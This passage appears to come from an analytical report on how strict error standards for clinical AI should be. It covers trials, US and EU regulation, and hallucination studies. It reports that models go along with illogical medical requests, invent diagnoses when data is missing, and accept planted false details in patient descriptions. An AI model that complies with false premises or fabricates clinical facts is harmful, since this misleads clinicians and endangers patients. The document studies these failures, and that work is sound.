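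The estimate has several weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of raters agreed only fairly well on whether a visit contained an error. The result also depended on more than the software. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as those who could not. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20%, against 40% in the other group, only after Penda fixed technical problems, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues.

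The raters also saw only the notes, and notes can improve more than care does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar second opinion at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescribing for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were mixed. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative.

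Patient outcomes are a better test. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial at 16 Penda clinics, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial did not show a benefit.

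The trial did find better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, and independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult. An expert panel judged 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small health benefit could justify using it.

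Individual clinicians are convinced that the tool has helped. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that it had led her to refer a child with a heart defect, who would otherwise "have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this are real benefits, but a trial of under 10,000 patients is too small to show how often they occur. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial could also have missed rare harms for the same reason.

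These trials therefore don't establish that strict standards lead to more deaths. They show that a tool with many errors can improve clinicians' recorded decisions, but not whether it reduces deaths. The benefit of using a language model also depends on what else a clinic could do. Penda had earlier introduced simple rule-based reminders alongside other quality work, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. A hospital that compares a language model only with unaided clinicians may credit the model with gains that a few good rules could have produced more predictably.

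### Net benefit and the patients an average hides

Net benefit weighs the sick patients a tool finds against its false alarms in a single number:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (patients with the condition whom the tool flags), FP is the number of false positives, and n is the total number of patients. The risk threshold, p, is the lowest risk at which a clinician would treat. A clinician whose threshold is 10% is willing to treat nine patients unnecessarily for each one who needs treatment. Each false positive therefore counts for one ninth of a true positive, the value of p/(1 − p) when p is 0.1.

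Suppose a tool produces 80 true positives and 150 false positives among 1,000 patients. With p at 10%, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.150 × 1/9, or 0.063, which is equivalent to finding 63 sick patients with no false positives. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, and that clinicians without the tool would find 60 of them and produce 90 false positives.

Now suppose the tool fails silently for a random tenth of the patients. The staff have come to depend on it, so they assume that patients without a flag are well and treat none of those it missed.

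| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without the tool | 60 | 90 | 0.050 |
| Tool works for everyone | 80 | 150 | 0.063 |
| Tool fails silently for a tenth | 72 | 135 | 0.057 |
| Tool fails for a tenth, but staff know and use their own judgement | 78 | 144 | 0.062 |

The silent failure lowers net benefit only from 0.063 to 0.057 per patient, which is still 0.007 better than care without the tool. A supporter of the comparison view would keep using it. If the hospital instead waited a year for a version without the fault, it would lose 0.007 per patient that year to gain about 0.006 per patient afterwards, and it would need more than another year to make up the loss.

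A supporter of the strict standard would look at the 100 patients for whom the tool failed. About ten of them have the condition and all ten go untreated, whereas clinicians working alone would have found six. The group's net benefit is zero, compared with 0.050 before the hospital bought the tool, so the tool has made these patients worse off. In practice the group may not be random. If the fault affects everyone whose blood tests come from one laboratory, the same patients are worse off each time while the hospital's average still looks good.

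Net benefit gives equal weight to a patient the tool saves and a patient it causes staff to miss. Someone who thinks a hospital has a stronger duty not to make patients worse off than to help additional ones will reject this weighting, however good the average is. Supporters of the comparison can reply that unaided clinicians also fail some groups without warning, and that a hospital can calculate net benefit separately for each group, though this works only for groups that someone has thought to check.

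The last row of the table suggests that the disagreement is smaller in practice. A notice that the tool is not working recovers about four fifths of the loss, even though the software gets no better, so people who care only about the average also have a reason to want failures announced.

The result also depends on the risk threshold for treatment. The working tool finds 20 more sick patients than the clinicians do, but raises 60 more false alarms. The tool is therefore better only if missing a case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below 25%. If a treatment has serious side effects and doctors set the threshold above 25%, the unaided clinicians would do better.

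### Whether people should expect fewer errors from AI

Most people hold AI to a higher standard than clinicians. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. One scenario described a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain to refer. She refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies and 66 of every 100 patients who do not need a referral. Physicians wanted an AI system to catch 95 of the emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups wanted it to cut unnecessary referrals to 50.

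An AI system that caught 90 emergencies and made 55 unnecessary referrals would beat the nurse on both counts but meet neither group's demands. If a clinic rejected it for that reason, six more of every 100 emergency patients would go home without the referral they needed. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it only has to declare everyone sick. The exact thresholds are uncertain because response rates were 45% for physicians and 31% for the public, but both groups asked for more than human accuracy in all three scenarios.

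The radiology staff in the Danish poll showed the same gap on a low-risk task. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that people disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of knee arthritis X-rays in earlier research, and that the hospital's AI tool had an error rate of 13%. The staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people, roughly what their colleagues achieve, but only 6.8% from AI, about half the tool's actual rate. The Danish researchers suspect that people forgive colleagues more readily because they know and like them.

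That is a poor reason for a stricter limit, since a wrong report does the patient the same harm whoever wrote it. A better reason is that a hospital knows roughly how its own radiologists perform, while the figures for a new tool often come from other hospitals and patients. A margin of safety therefore makes sense until the hospital has tested the tool on its own patients. The case for the margin weakens as those results come in, and it never justified the Swedish public's demand for no missed emergencies.

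Accuracy may not be the only concern. In a survey that Silverberg describes, only 20.4% of patients would accept AI as the sole reader of their scans, even if it was quicker or more accurate than a radiologist. The Danish researchers also mention fear of unknown errors, which resembles the worry behind the strict standard. A lower error limit does little to relieve that fear, because a radiologist still does not know which reports to check.

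## The case for setting the standard by risk

A reminder about Mrs Hale's diabetes test and a suggested dose of digoxin may appear on the same screen. A wrong reminder sends her on a needless trip to the laboratory, but a wrong dose could kill her. A single error limit would be too strict for the reminder or too loose for the dose. People who hold the middle view set the standard task by task, and accept fewer errors when an error could do more harm, would be hard for clinicians to notice, or could not be undone.

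Supporters of a risk-based standard agree with supporters of the strict standard that unnoticed errors are the dangerous ones, but they worry less about errors that do little damage. They also agree that refusing a useful tool has drawbacks, so they would allow low-risk tools into use early. Hospitals have few clinicians with time to test software, and those clinicians prevent more harm by testing dose calculators than by testing reminders. For *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues consulted a panel of 20 people, including patients, clinicians and developers of record systems. They list risk-based policies on when to use generative AI among six critical needs.

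A simple formula expresses the idea:

Highest acceptable error rate = tolerated harm per use ÷ (harm from an uncorrected error × share of errors that nobody corrects in time)

Suppose a hospital gives a typical error in a visit note a harm score of 1 and tolerates one point of harm per 1,000 uses. If doctors correct 90% of these errors before they cause harm, the limit on the error rate is 0.001 ÷ (1 × 0.1), or one error in 100 notes. A wrong dose might score 20, and staff might correct 80% of wrong doses in time. The limit is then 0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.2), or one error in 4,000 suggestions. These scores are invented, and no hospital could measure harm this precisely, but the formula shows that the limit depends on how often staff correct errors as well as on the software.

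### A visit note, a dose and a sepsis alert

A week after leaving hospital, Mrs Hale sees her family doctor. One program drafts the visit note from their conversation, and another suggests a digoxin dose based on her age, weight and kidney function. The table compares these two tasks with the sepsis alert that brought a nurse to her hospital bed.

| | Visit note | Digoxin dose | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
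| Harm | Usually small, but larger if later doctors rely on the error | Poisoning, or a heart condition without enough treatment | False alarm: wasted time, perhaps needless antibiotics. Missed case: organ failure or death |
| Checking | Easy that day for the doctor who was in the room | A few minutes, if the screen shows the inputs | False alarm: a nurse examines the patient. Missed case: nothing prompts a check |
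| Undoing | Edit the note, unless others have already copied it | Easy before she takes the tablet, hard afterwards | False alarm: stop the treatment. Missed case: nobody can recover the lost hours |

The loosest standard is enough for the note only if the doctor reads it soon after the conversation. A cardiologist who reads the wrong digoxin dose in it a month later has no memory of the conversation to check it against. A hospital could therefore set a stricter standard for the medication list than for the paragraph about Mrs Hale's holiday, even though the same model writes both.

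The sepsis alert needs two standards, one for false alarms and one for missed cases. Nurses can tolerate a fair number of false alarms because they can check each one at the bedside. Missed cases are worse on all three tests, but a limit near zero would cause far too many false alarms. It is more sensible to require that nurses keep up their routine checks and that the hospital tells them whenever the model stops running. A patient the alert misses is then no worse off than she would have been without the software.

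### What US law exempts

Congress adopted part of this reasoning in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The current FDA guidance on the exemption dates from January 29, 2026. It replaced a version issued on January 6, which had itself replaced one from 2022. Software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

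1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitors, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. FDA takes this to exclude tools for patients and tools that direct the professional's judgement.
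4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the closest the law comes to a rule against surprises. FDA recommends that vendors meet it by describing the intended patients, the inputs, how they developed the algorithm and how it performed in studies. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data for the patient. Two examples in the guidance fail on this criterion alone. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose which information it used. The other ranks treatments for depression without giving the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

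Urgency also rules out the exemption, because a hurried clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA's requirements, but one that uses the same data to predict the risk for the next 24 hours is a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth.

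The 2026 revision relaxed the rules for software that offers a single recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. FDA still considers single-recommendation software a device, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. This could cover a program that recommends one antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so the vendor has to decide whether the patient has only one reasonable option.

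A program that points out low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is exempt, but one that estimates the chance of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk is a device because it gives a specific instruction in an emergency. Sepsis alarms are devices for the same reason. Under the guidance, patient summaries and help with discharge papers are exempt, and a visit note that only records what happened is even further from a recommendation.

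The exemption does not always follow risk. Any program that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion for exemption, however minor its advice, while drug-allergy warnings are exempt even though a patient could die if one is missing. As a safeguard, Congress let the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation, after giving notice and inviting comments, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

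### A risk grid for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA described a more explicit system of risk tiers in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The system places each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving general information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting without supervision. The other is the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output.

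*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists some of the FDA paper's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain carries a lot, though both only give information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

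Vendors could not lower a tool's risk by rewording its output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "recommend". Innolitics adds that a disclaimer telling patients to talk to their doctor would make no difference. FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. A tool may also change tiers over time. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "category drift" when administrative or wellness software gradually becomes part of diagnosis or treatment.

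Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require or how the regions correspond to the existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

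One of the paper's questions is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, because studies before launch are expensive and capture only one version of the software. Under the middle view, the trade would suit software for visit notes better than software for doses, because monitoring finds an error after it has happened, which is acceptable when someone can still correct it.

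### Updates, disclosure and European law

A tool that was safe at launch can become unsafe after an update. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get updates approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass, and the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make these changes without submitting a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

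For example, the maker of Mrs Hale's sepsis model could plan to refit it whenever a hospital replaces its blood analysers. It would name the test data and the lowest acceptable sensitivity in advance, and would not release a version that fell short. Extending the model to children would probably need a new application. Lee and colleagues point out that these plans offer less structure for unplanned changes, such as a gradual shift in the patients a hospital treats. Exempt software needs no plan, so the vendor of a chart summariser can replace the underlying model without asking FDA.

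Disclosure rules cover some of this exempt software. ONC certifies electronic record systems, and its 2024 rule, HTI-1, requires certified systems to give users access to 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools supplied by the system's developer, including their intended use, training data and validation results. The requirement took effect in January 2025, but ONC proposed removing it that December. Disclosure helps a hospital choose a product more than it helps a doctor at the bedside, who needs to know whether a particular output is wrong.

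European law relies less on the doctor's review. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, though some older devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if the resulting decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

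The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need assessment by an outside body. Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* lists several, including managing risks, using representative data, declaring accuracy and monitoring performance after sale. The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponing them to August 2028. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. Lee and colleagues expect it to expose manufacturers to strict liability when poor documentation prevents a court from determining how a failure happened.

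None of these US or EU rules sets a numerical error limit. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a change control plan contains figures that the manufacturer proposes and FDA reviews. Published figures such as CHAI's 5% for hallucinations are voluntary. The lack of a universal limit is consistent with the middle view, because an error rate that is acceptable in visit notes would be dangerous in doses. But it also lets a manufacturer propose a figure it already knows it can meet.

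### Three promises to users

Kelly, an engineer at the University of Limerick, proposed in March 2026 that developers make three promises about a clinical AI system. A hospital would know in advance what evidence supports each promise and what the hospital will do if the system does not meet one. He calls this a contract, meaning a professional agreement that does not settle legal liability.

The reliability promise is that the system's risk estimates are well calibrated. One measure is the expected calibration error. The hospital sorts predictions into groups by predicted risk, finds the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each group, and averages the gaps:

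Expected calibration error = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |observed rate − predicted rate|

Suppose a sepsis model predicts an average risk of 5% for 800 patients, of whom 6% develop sepsis, and 30% for another 200, of whom 40% do. The model understates the risk by ten percentage points for the patients who most need attention, but its average error, weighted by group size, is only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 points.

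The promise on scope and equity guards against some of the failures in particular groups that an overall average can hide. The developer states which patients and settings the system is for, and reports accuracy and calibration separately by age, sex, ethnicity or type of illness. If performance in one group worsens, the hospital can recalibrate the model, suspend it or exclude that group from its stated use. Exclusion makes the system's limits explicit, but those patients then get no help from it. Kelly accepts that some groups will be too small to test.

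Under the promise on shift and uncertainty, the system becomes less confident when patients differ from those in its training data, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Kelly illustrates this with PrISM, a prototype he developed using data from 1,068 patients to screen referrals to an online mental health service in Denmark. It could decline to answer when its uncertainty exceeded that of 95% of validation cases. About one ordinary case in 20 would then go to a clinician, and a rise to one in eight would suggest that the patients or the data had changed.

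Negative log-likelihood, one of Kelly's measures, cannot trigger this kind of referral. It penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so the hospital can calculate it only once it knows the outcome. The hospital can calculate predictive entropy immediately, and it is highest when the model gives every outcome the same probability. But a model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar patient has low entropy, so the hospital would get no warning.

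In Kelly's plan, the developer produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and after each update or change in the patient population. He acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so he defines a breach as a material worsening from the system's performance at launch and leaves the hospital to define "material". This detects change well, but a system that was poor at launch and stayed equally poor would never be in breach. The hospital still needs something like the formula above to decide whether the starting level was acceptable. Kelly designed the promises mainly for models that sort patients into categories and only suggests that they might later extend to language models.

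### Limiting what the model may do

A hospital can also lower the risk of a task by giving the model less of it, for example through abstention, in which the software gives no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a model makes 1,000 dose suggestions, 40 of them wrong, and the hospital withholds the 100 with the lowest confidence. If those 100 include 28 of the wrong doses, 12 remain among the other 900, and the error rate falls from 4% to 1.3%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 100 include about four wrong doses and the error rate stays at about 4%.

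Abstention also creates work, because clinicians must handle the withheld cases themselves, and these may be the hardest ones. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper includes tests in which both false confidence and refusing too often would count as safety failures.

Another method leaves calculations and limits to fixed rules. A language model might read Mrs Hale's notes and find her weight, her kidney result and her current digoxin dose. Ordinary software then converts the units, looks up the drug's code, calculates the dose and rejects anything above a maximum that the hospital's pharmacists have set. If the model misreads 125 micrograms as 125 milligrams, a thousand times too much, the rule blocks the dose every time. Innolitics describes a similar design in an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, with a conversational model around a fixed protocol.

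Fixed rules are better at catching impossible values than plausible mistakes. Suppose Mrs Hale's kidneys have worsened and she now needs 62.5 micrograms, but the model picks out last year's kidney result. The rule correctly calculates 125 micrograms from the wrong number, and that dose is well below the maximum, so the limit doesn't catch the error. Showing the kidney result and its date beside the dose would give the doctor a chance to notice it. The software should also stop when it finds no recent result, instead of assuming that her kidneys are normal. The rules also depend on lists of codes, which can be incomplete, as the missing penicillin warning showed.

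### When review fails

The middle view's main weakness is that it allows more errors where clinicians are supposed to catch them. FDA's fourth criterion concerns what the vendor intends clinicians to be able to do. A vendor can satisfy it by displaying sources and inputs, and the guidance says only that developers may need usability tests in some cases. Nobody has to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians actually reject.

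Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which 35% to 45% of primary care physicians sent patients AI-drafted messages containing errors without editing them. The hospital in the earlier example allowed one error in 100 notes because it assumed that doctors would correct 90% of them. If they correct only 60%, the limit should be one in 400, and a tool that just meets the original limit does four times the harm the hospital agreed to accept.

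Supporters can reply that hospitals should measure how well clinicians review the tool's output and apply a stricter standard where review fails. For example, a hospital could put known errors into test drafts and use the share that doctors catch to calculate risk. FDA already makes a similar but crude adjustment when it denies the exemption to tools for urgent decisions, because it assumes that hurried clinicians will not review the advice.

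Measuring doctors' review of warnings does not help when a warning is missing, as with the new penicillin tablet, because the doctor has nothing to review. The exemption still covers the allergy rule even if the rule fails to fire when it should.

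## Can invented content be reduced to almost nothing?

If developers could almost eliminate hallucinations, chart summaries would come much closer to the strict standard, and hospitals would depend less on doctors' review. Developers have cut hallucinations sharply on some tasks, but when researchers evaluated an Epic summariser in 2026, their checking software still flagged an average of about seven facts per summary.

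### How a model comes to write something false

During training, a language model predicts each next word and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty. The penalty does not measure whether a sentence is true of a particular patient. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trace medical hallucinations to this kind of training, which they say fosters overconfidence.

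Suppose Mrs Hale's notes list digoxin and a blood thinner but give no reason for either. Many patients who take both have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, so a statement that she has it is a likely continuation of the text. The model may write this even if her doctors prescribed the digoxin for heart failure and the blood thinner for a clot in her leg. It can produce a nonexistent medical code in the same way.

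Later stages of training can encourage guessing. Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help its score. If a wrong answer cost k points instead, the expected score from answering would be:

Expected score = p − k(1 − p)

The score is positive only if p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of nine points (k = 9), the model does better by declining unless it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Developers can therefore discourage guessing by how they score answers, provided the model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy.

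Models also tend to go along with the person asking. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes research in which models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to object. For example, a doctor who asks when a patient had her stroke may get a date even if she never had one.

Missing information can also cause models to invent content. A student at Carnegie Mellon University tested Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini on medical questions after removing the images they needed. In 18% of cases, the models made up a diagnosis, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). In a hospital, the missing item could be a scan done elsewhere or a note that did not fit into the model's input.

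When a record is long, the software has to choose which notes the model reads. A common method converts the question and each passage of the record into lists of numbers, then retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This finds passages on the same topic, but they may not be about the patient. For example, a search for heart disease might retrieve a family history saying that Mrs Hale's sister had a heart attack in 2021. If the software splits the passage after the word "sister" and retrieves only the second part, the model gets just a diagnosis and a date, and the summary may say that Mrs Hale had the heart attack.

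Even when given the right passages, a model can get the order or cause of events wrong. According to one AI summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The record showed that the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A reader who knew only that the dose had risen would find the invented reason plausible.

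*Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes a similar error. Models identified an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug that often causes a dry cough, as the cause of a patient's cough, although the timeline in the question ruled this out. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations in the tests by Kim and colleagues attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about time or cause. Teaching the models more medical facts would probably not fix most of those errors.

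### Epic's summariser at Mount Sinai

The most detailed evidence from working hospitals comes from Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a chart summariser built into the record system, across seven hospitals and posted their results in August 2026. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

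Checking that many summaries by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers built an AI agent to do it. The agent split each summary into single facts, such as a drug's name or dose, and judged whether each was a hallucination. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared its judgments with physicians' on another five, which contained 295 facts. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 facts, and it flagged 11.79% of those facts as hallucinations. This is an average of about seven flagged facts per summary, out of about 60.

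The agent agreed with the physicians on all but nine of the facts in the five test summaries (96.95%), but an agent that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 88% if those summaries had the same hallucination rate as the rest. The true rate across the hospitals would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the agent performs on unusual charts, but none of these possibilities brings the rate close to zero.

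Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, which may be too strong. Hallucination studies often include distorted facts, such as a real symptom with the wrong cause, along with pure inventions. In the 11.79% figure, a wrong date for an old operation also counts as much as a drug allergy that the patient does not have. The figure shows that doctors would often meet unsupported statements, but not how many of these could have changed a patient's treatment.

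On average, the summariser used only 5.8% of a patient's notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Hospital notes repeat much of the same information, so a summary based on a few of them could still be good if the software picked the right ones. But a doctor reading a polished summary has little reason to suspect that the tool didn't use most of the notes. If Mrs Hale's new blood thinner is mentioned only in the unused notes, a model that summarised the selected notes more accurately would still leave it out.

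The researchers also compared 385 summaries with a second version produced by the tool. The two versions were word for word the same in 32.7% of pairs and had the same meaning in 37.9%. If the second figure includes the first, about 126 pairs were identical, 20 used different words for the same content, and 239 differed in content, so when the wording changed, the meaning nearly always changed too. Some changes may have been harmless or even correct, for example if someone had added a note between the two versions. But two doctors who request a summary of the same patient may get different information without knowing it.

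A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, which makes the output more repeatable. If that word is wrong, the tool will repeat the error. Hospitals need repeatability so that staff can learn what a tool does, but repeatability is weak evidence that the content is true.

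In the Mount Sinai survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient and 46.1% used it frequently. 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science treats this as a sign of scepticism, but it could equally be a reason for concern, because the tool's average summary contained about seven flagged facts. These figures don't show whether clinicians would have caught the important ones.

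Even a low rate of invented content matters at Epic's scale. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a company white paper that argues for outside evaluation of such tools, reports that clinicians and others use Epic's chart summarisation more than 16 million times a month. If 1% of those summaries contained dangerous invented content, that would be more than 160,000 a month.

### Lower rates, and much higher ones

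The lowest rate in the published range, 1.47%, comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, which makes note-writing software, so they had a commercial interest in a low rate, but they also published the set-ups that failed.

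Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained hallucinations. Of these, 43% were outright fabrications and 30% were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. A negation might record, for example, that a patient did not have a symptom she had reported. The rest put information in the wrong context or invented a cause.

The doctors also checked the 49,590 sentences of the transcripts and found that the notes omitted relevant content from 3.45% of them. They judged 44% of hallucinations to be major, compared with 17% of omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A company that concentrated on hallucinations would therefore be addressing the smaller share of major errors.

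*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted errors per summary instead of per sentence. GPT-4 produced at least one hallucination in 42 of 100 summaries and omitted relevant information from 47. Only 33 had no errors of any kind.

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks involving medical reasoning and finding medical information. For the median general-purpose model, 76.6% of answers were free of hallucinations. The figure for models specialised in medicine was 51.3%, which suggests that a medical label on a product does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. However, there were only four medical models, and they may have been weaker in other ways. Of 70 clinicians surveyed in several countries, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The survey does not measure how often hallucinations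 occur, because a clinician who had seen only one in a year of use would still answer yes.

The highest hallucination rates come from tests that deliberately include false information in the prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, and gave them to six models. An answer counted as a hallucination if it accepted or elaborated on the false detail, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A model could pass by questioning the detail or not mentioning it. The models' failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%.

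GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on questions containing a false detail, but much better on ordinary medical questions. In Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports that, with its longer reasoning switched on, GPT-5 hallucinated on 1.6% of medical questions, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4o.

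False premises are a fairly realistic test. Doctors copy old notes forward, and in the survey by Bell and colleagues, one in five patients who had read their notes reported a mistake. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger test, published in February 2026, that included real discharge summaries with one false recommendation added. Across nine models and more than a million prompts, the researchers found that models can repeat false claims that appear in realistic hospital notes.

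### Why these figures do not form a ranking

The studies divide their hallucinations by different things.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in notes by GPT-4 | 1.47% |
| ICT&health | Medical questions put to GPT-5 with longer reasoning | 1.6% |
| Yesil Science | Single facts in summaries by Epic's tool | 11.79% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers from the median general-purpose model | 23.4% |
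| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | Whole summaries by GPT-4 with at least one hallucination | 42% |
| Omar and colleagues | Runs in which GPT-5 accepted a planted falsehood | 65% |

The 1.47% and 42% figures describe similar performance. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, so at 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes of that length would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the per-sentence or the per-note rate for the same product.

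The reported hallucination rate also depends on how carefully reviewers check. Physicians in Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot reported hallucinations in 2% of the summaries they rated, but they were busy and mostly intended to use the drafts they were judging, whereas the Mount Sinai agent tested every fact. Stanford's tool may well be better, but to find out how much better, the same reviewers would have to examine both tools with the same method.

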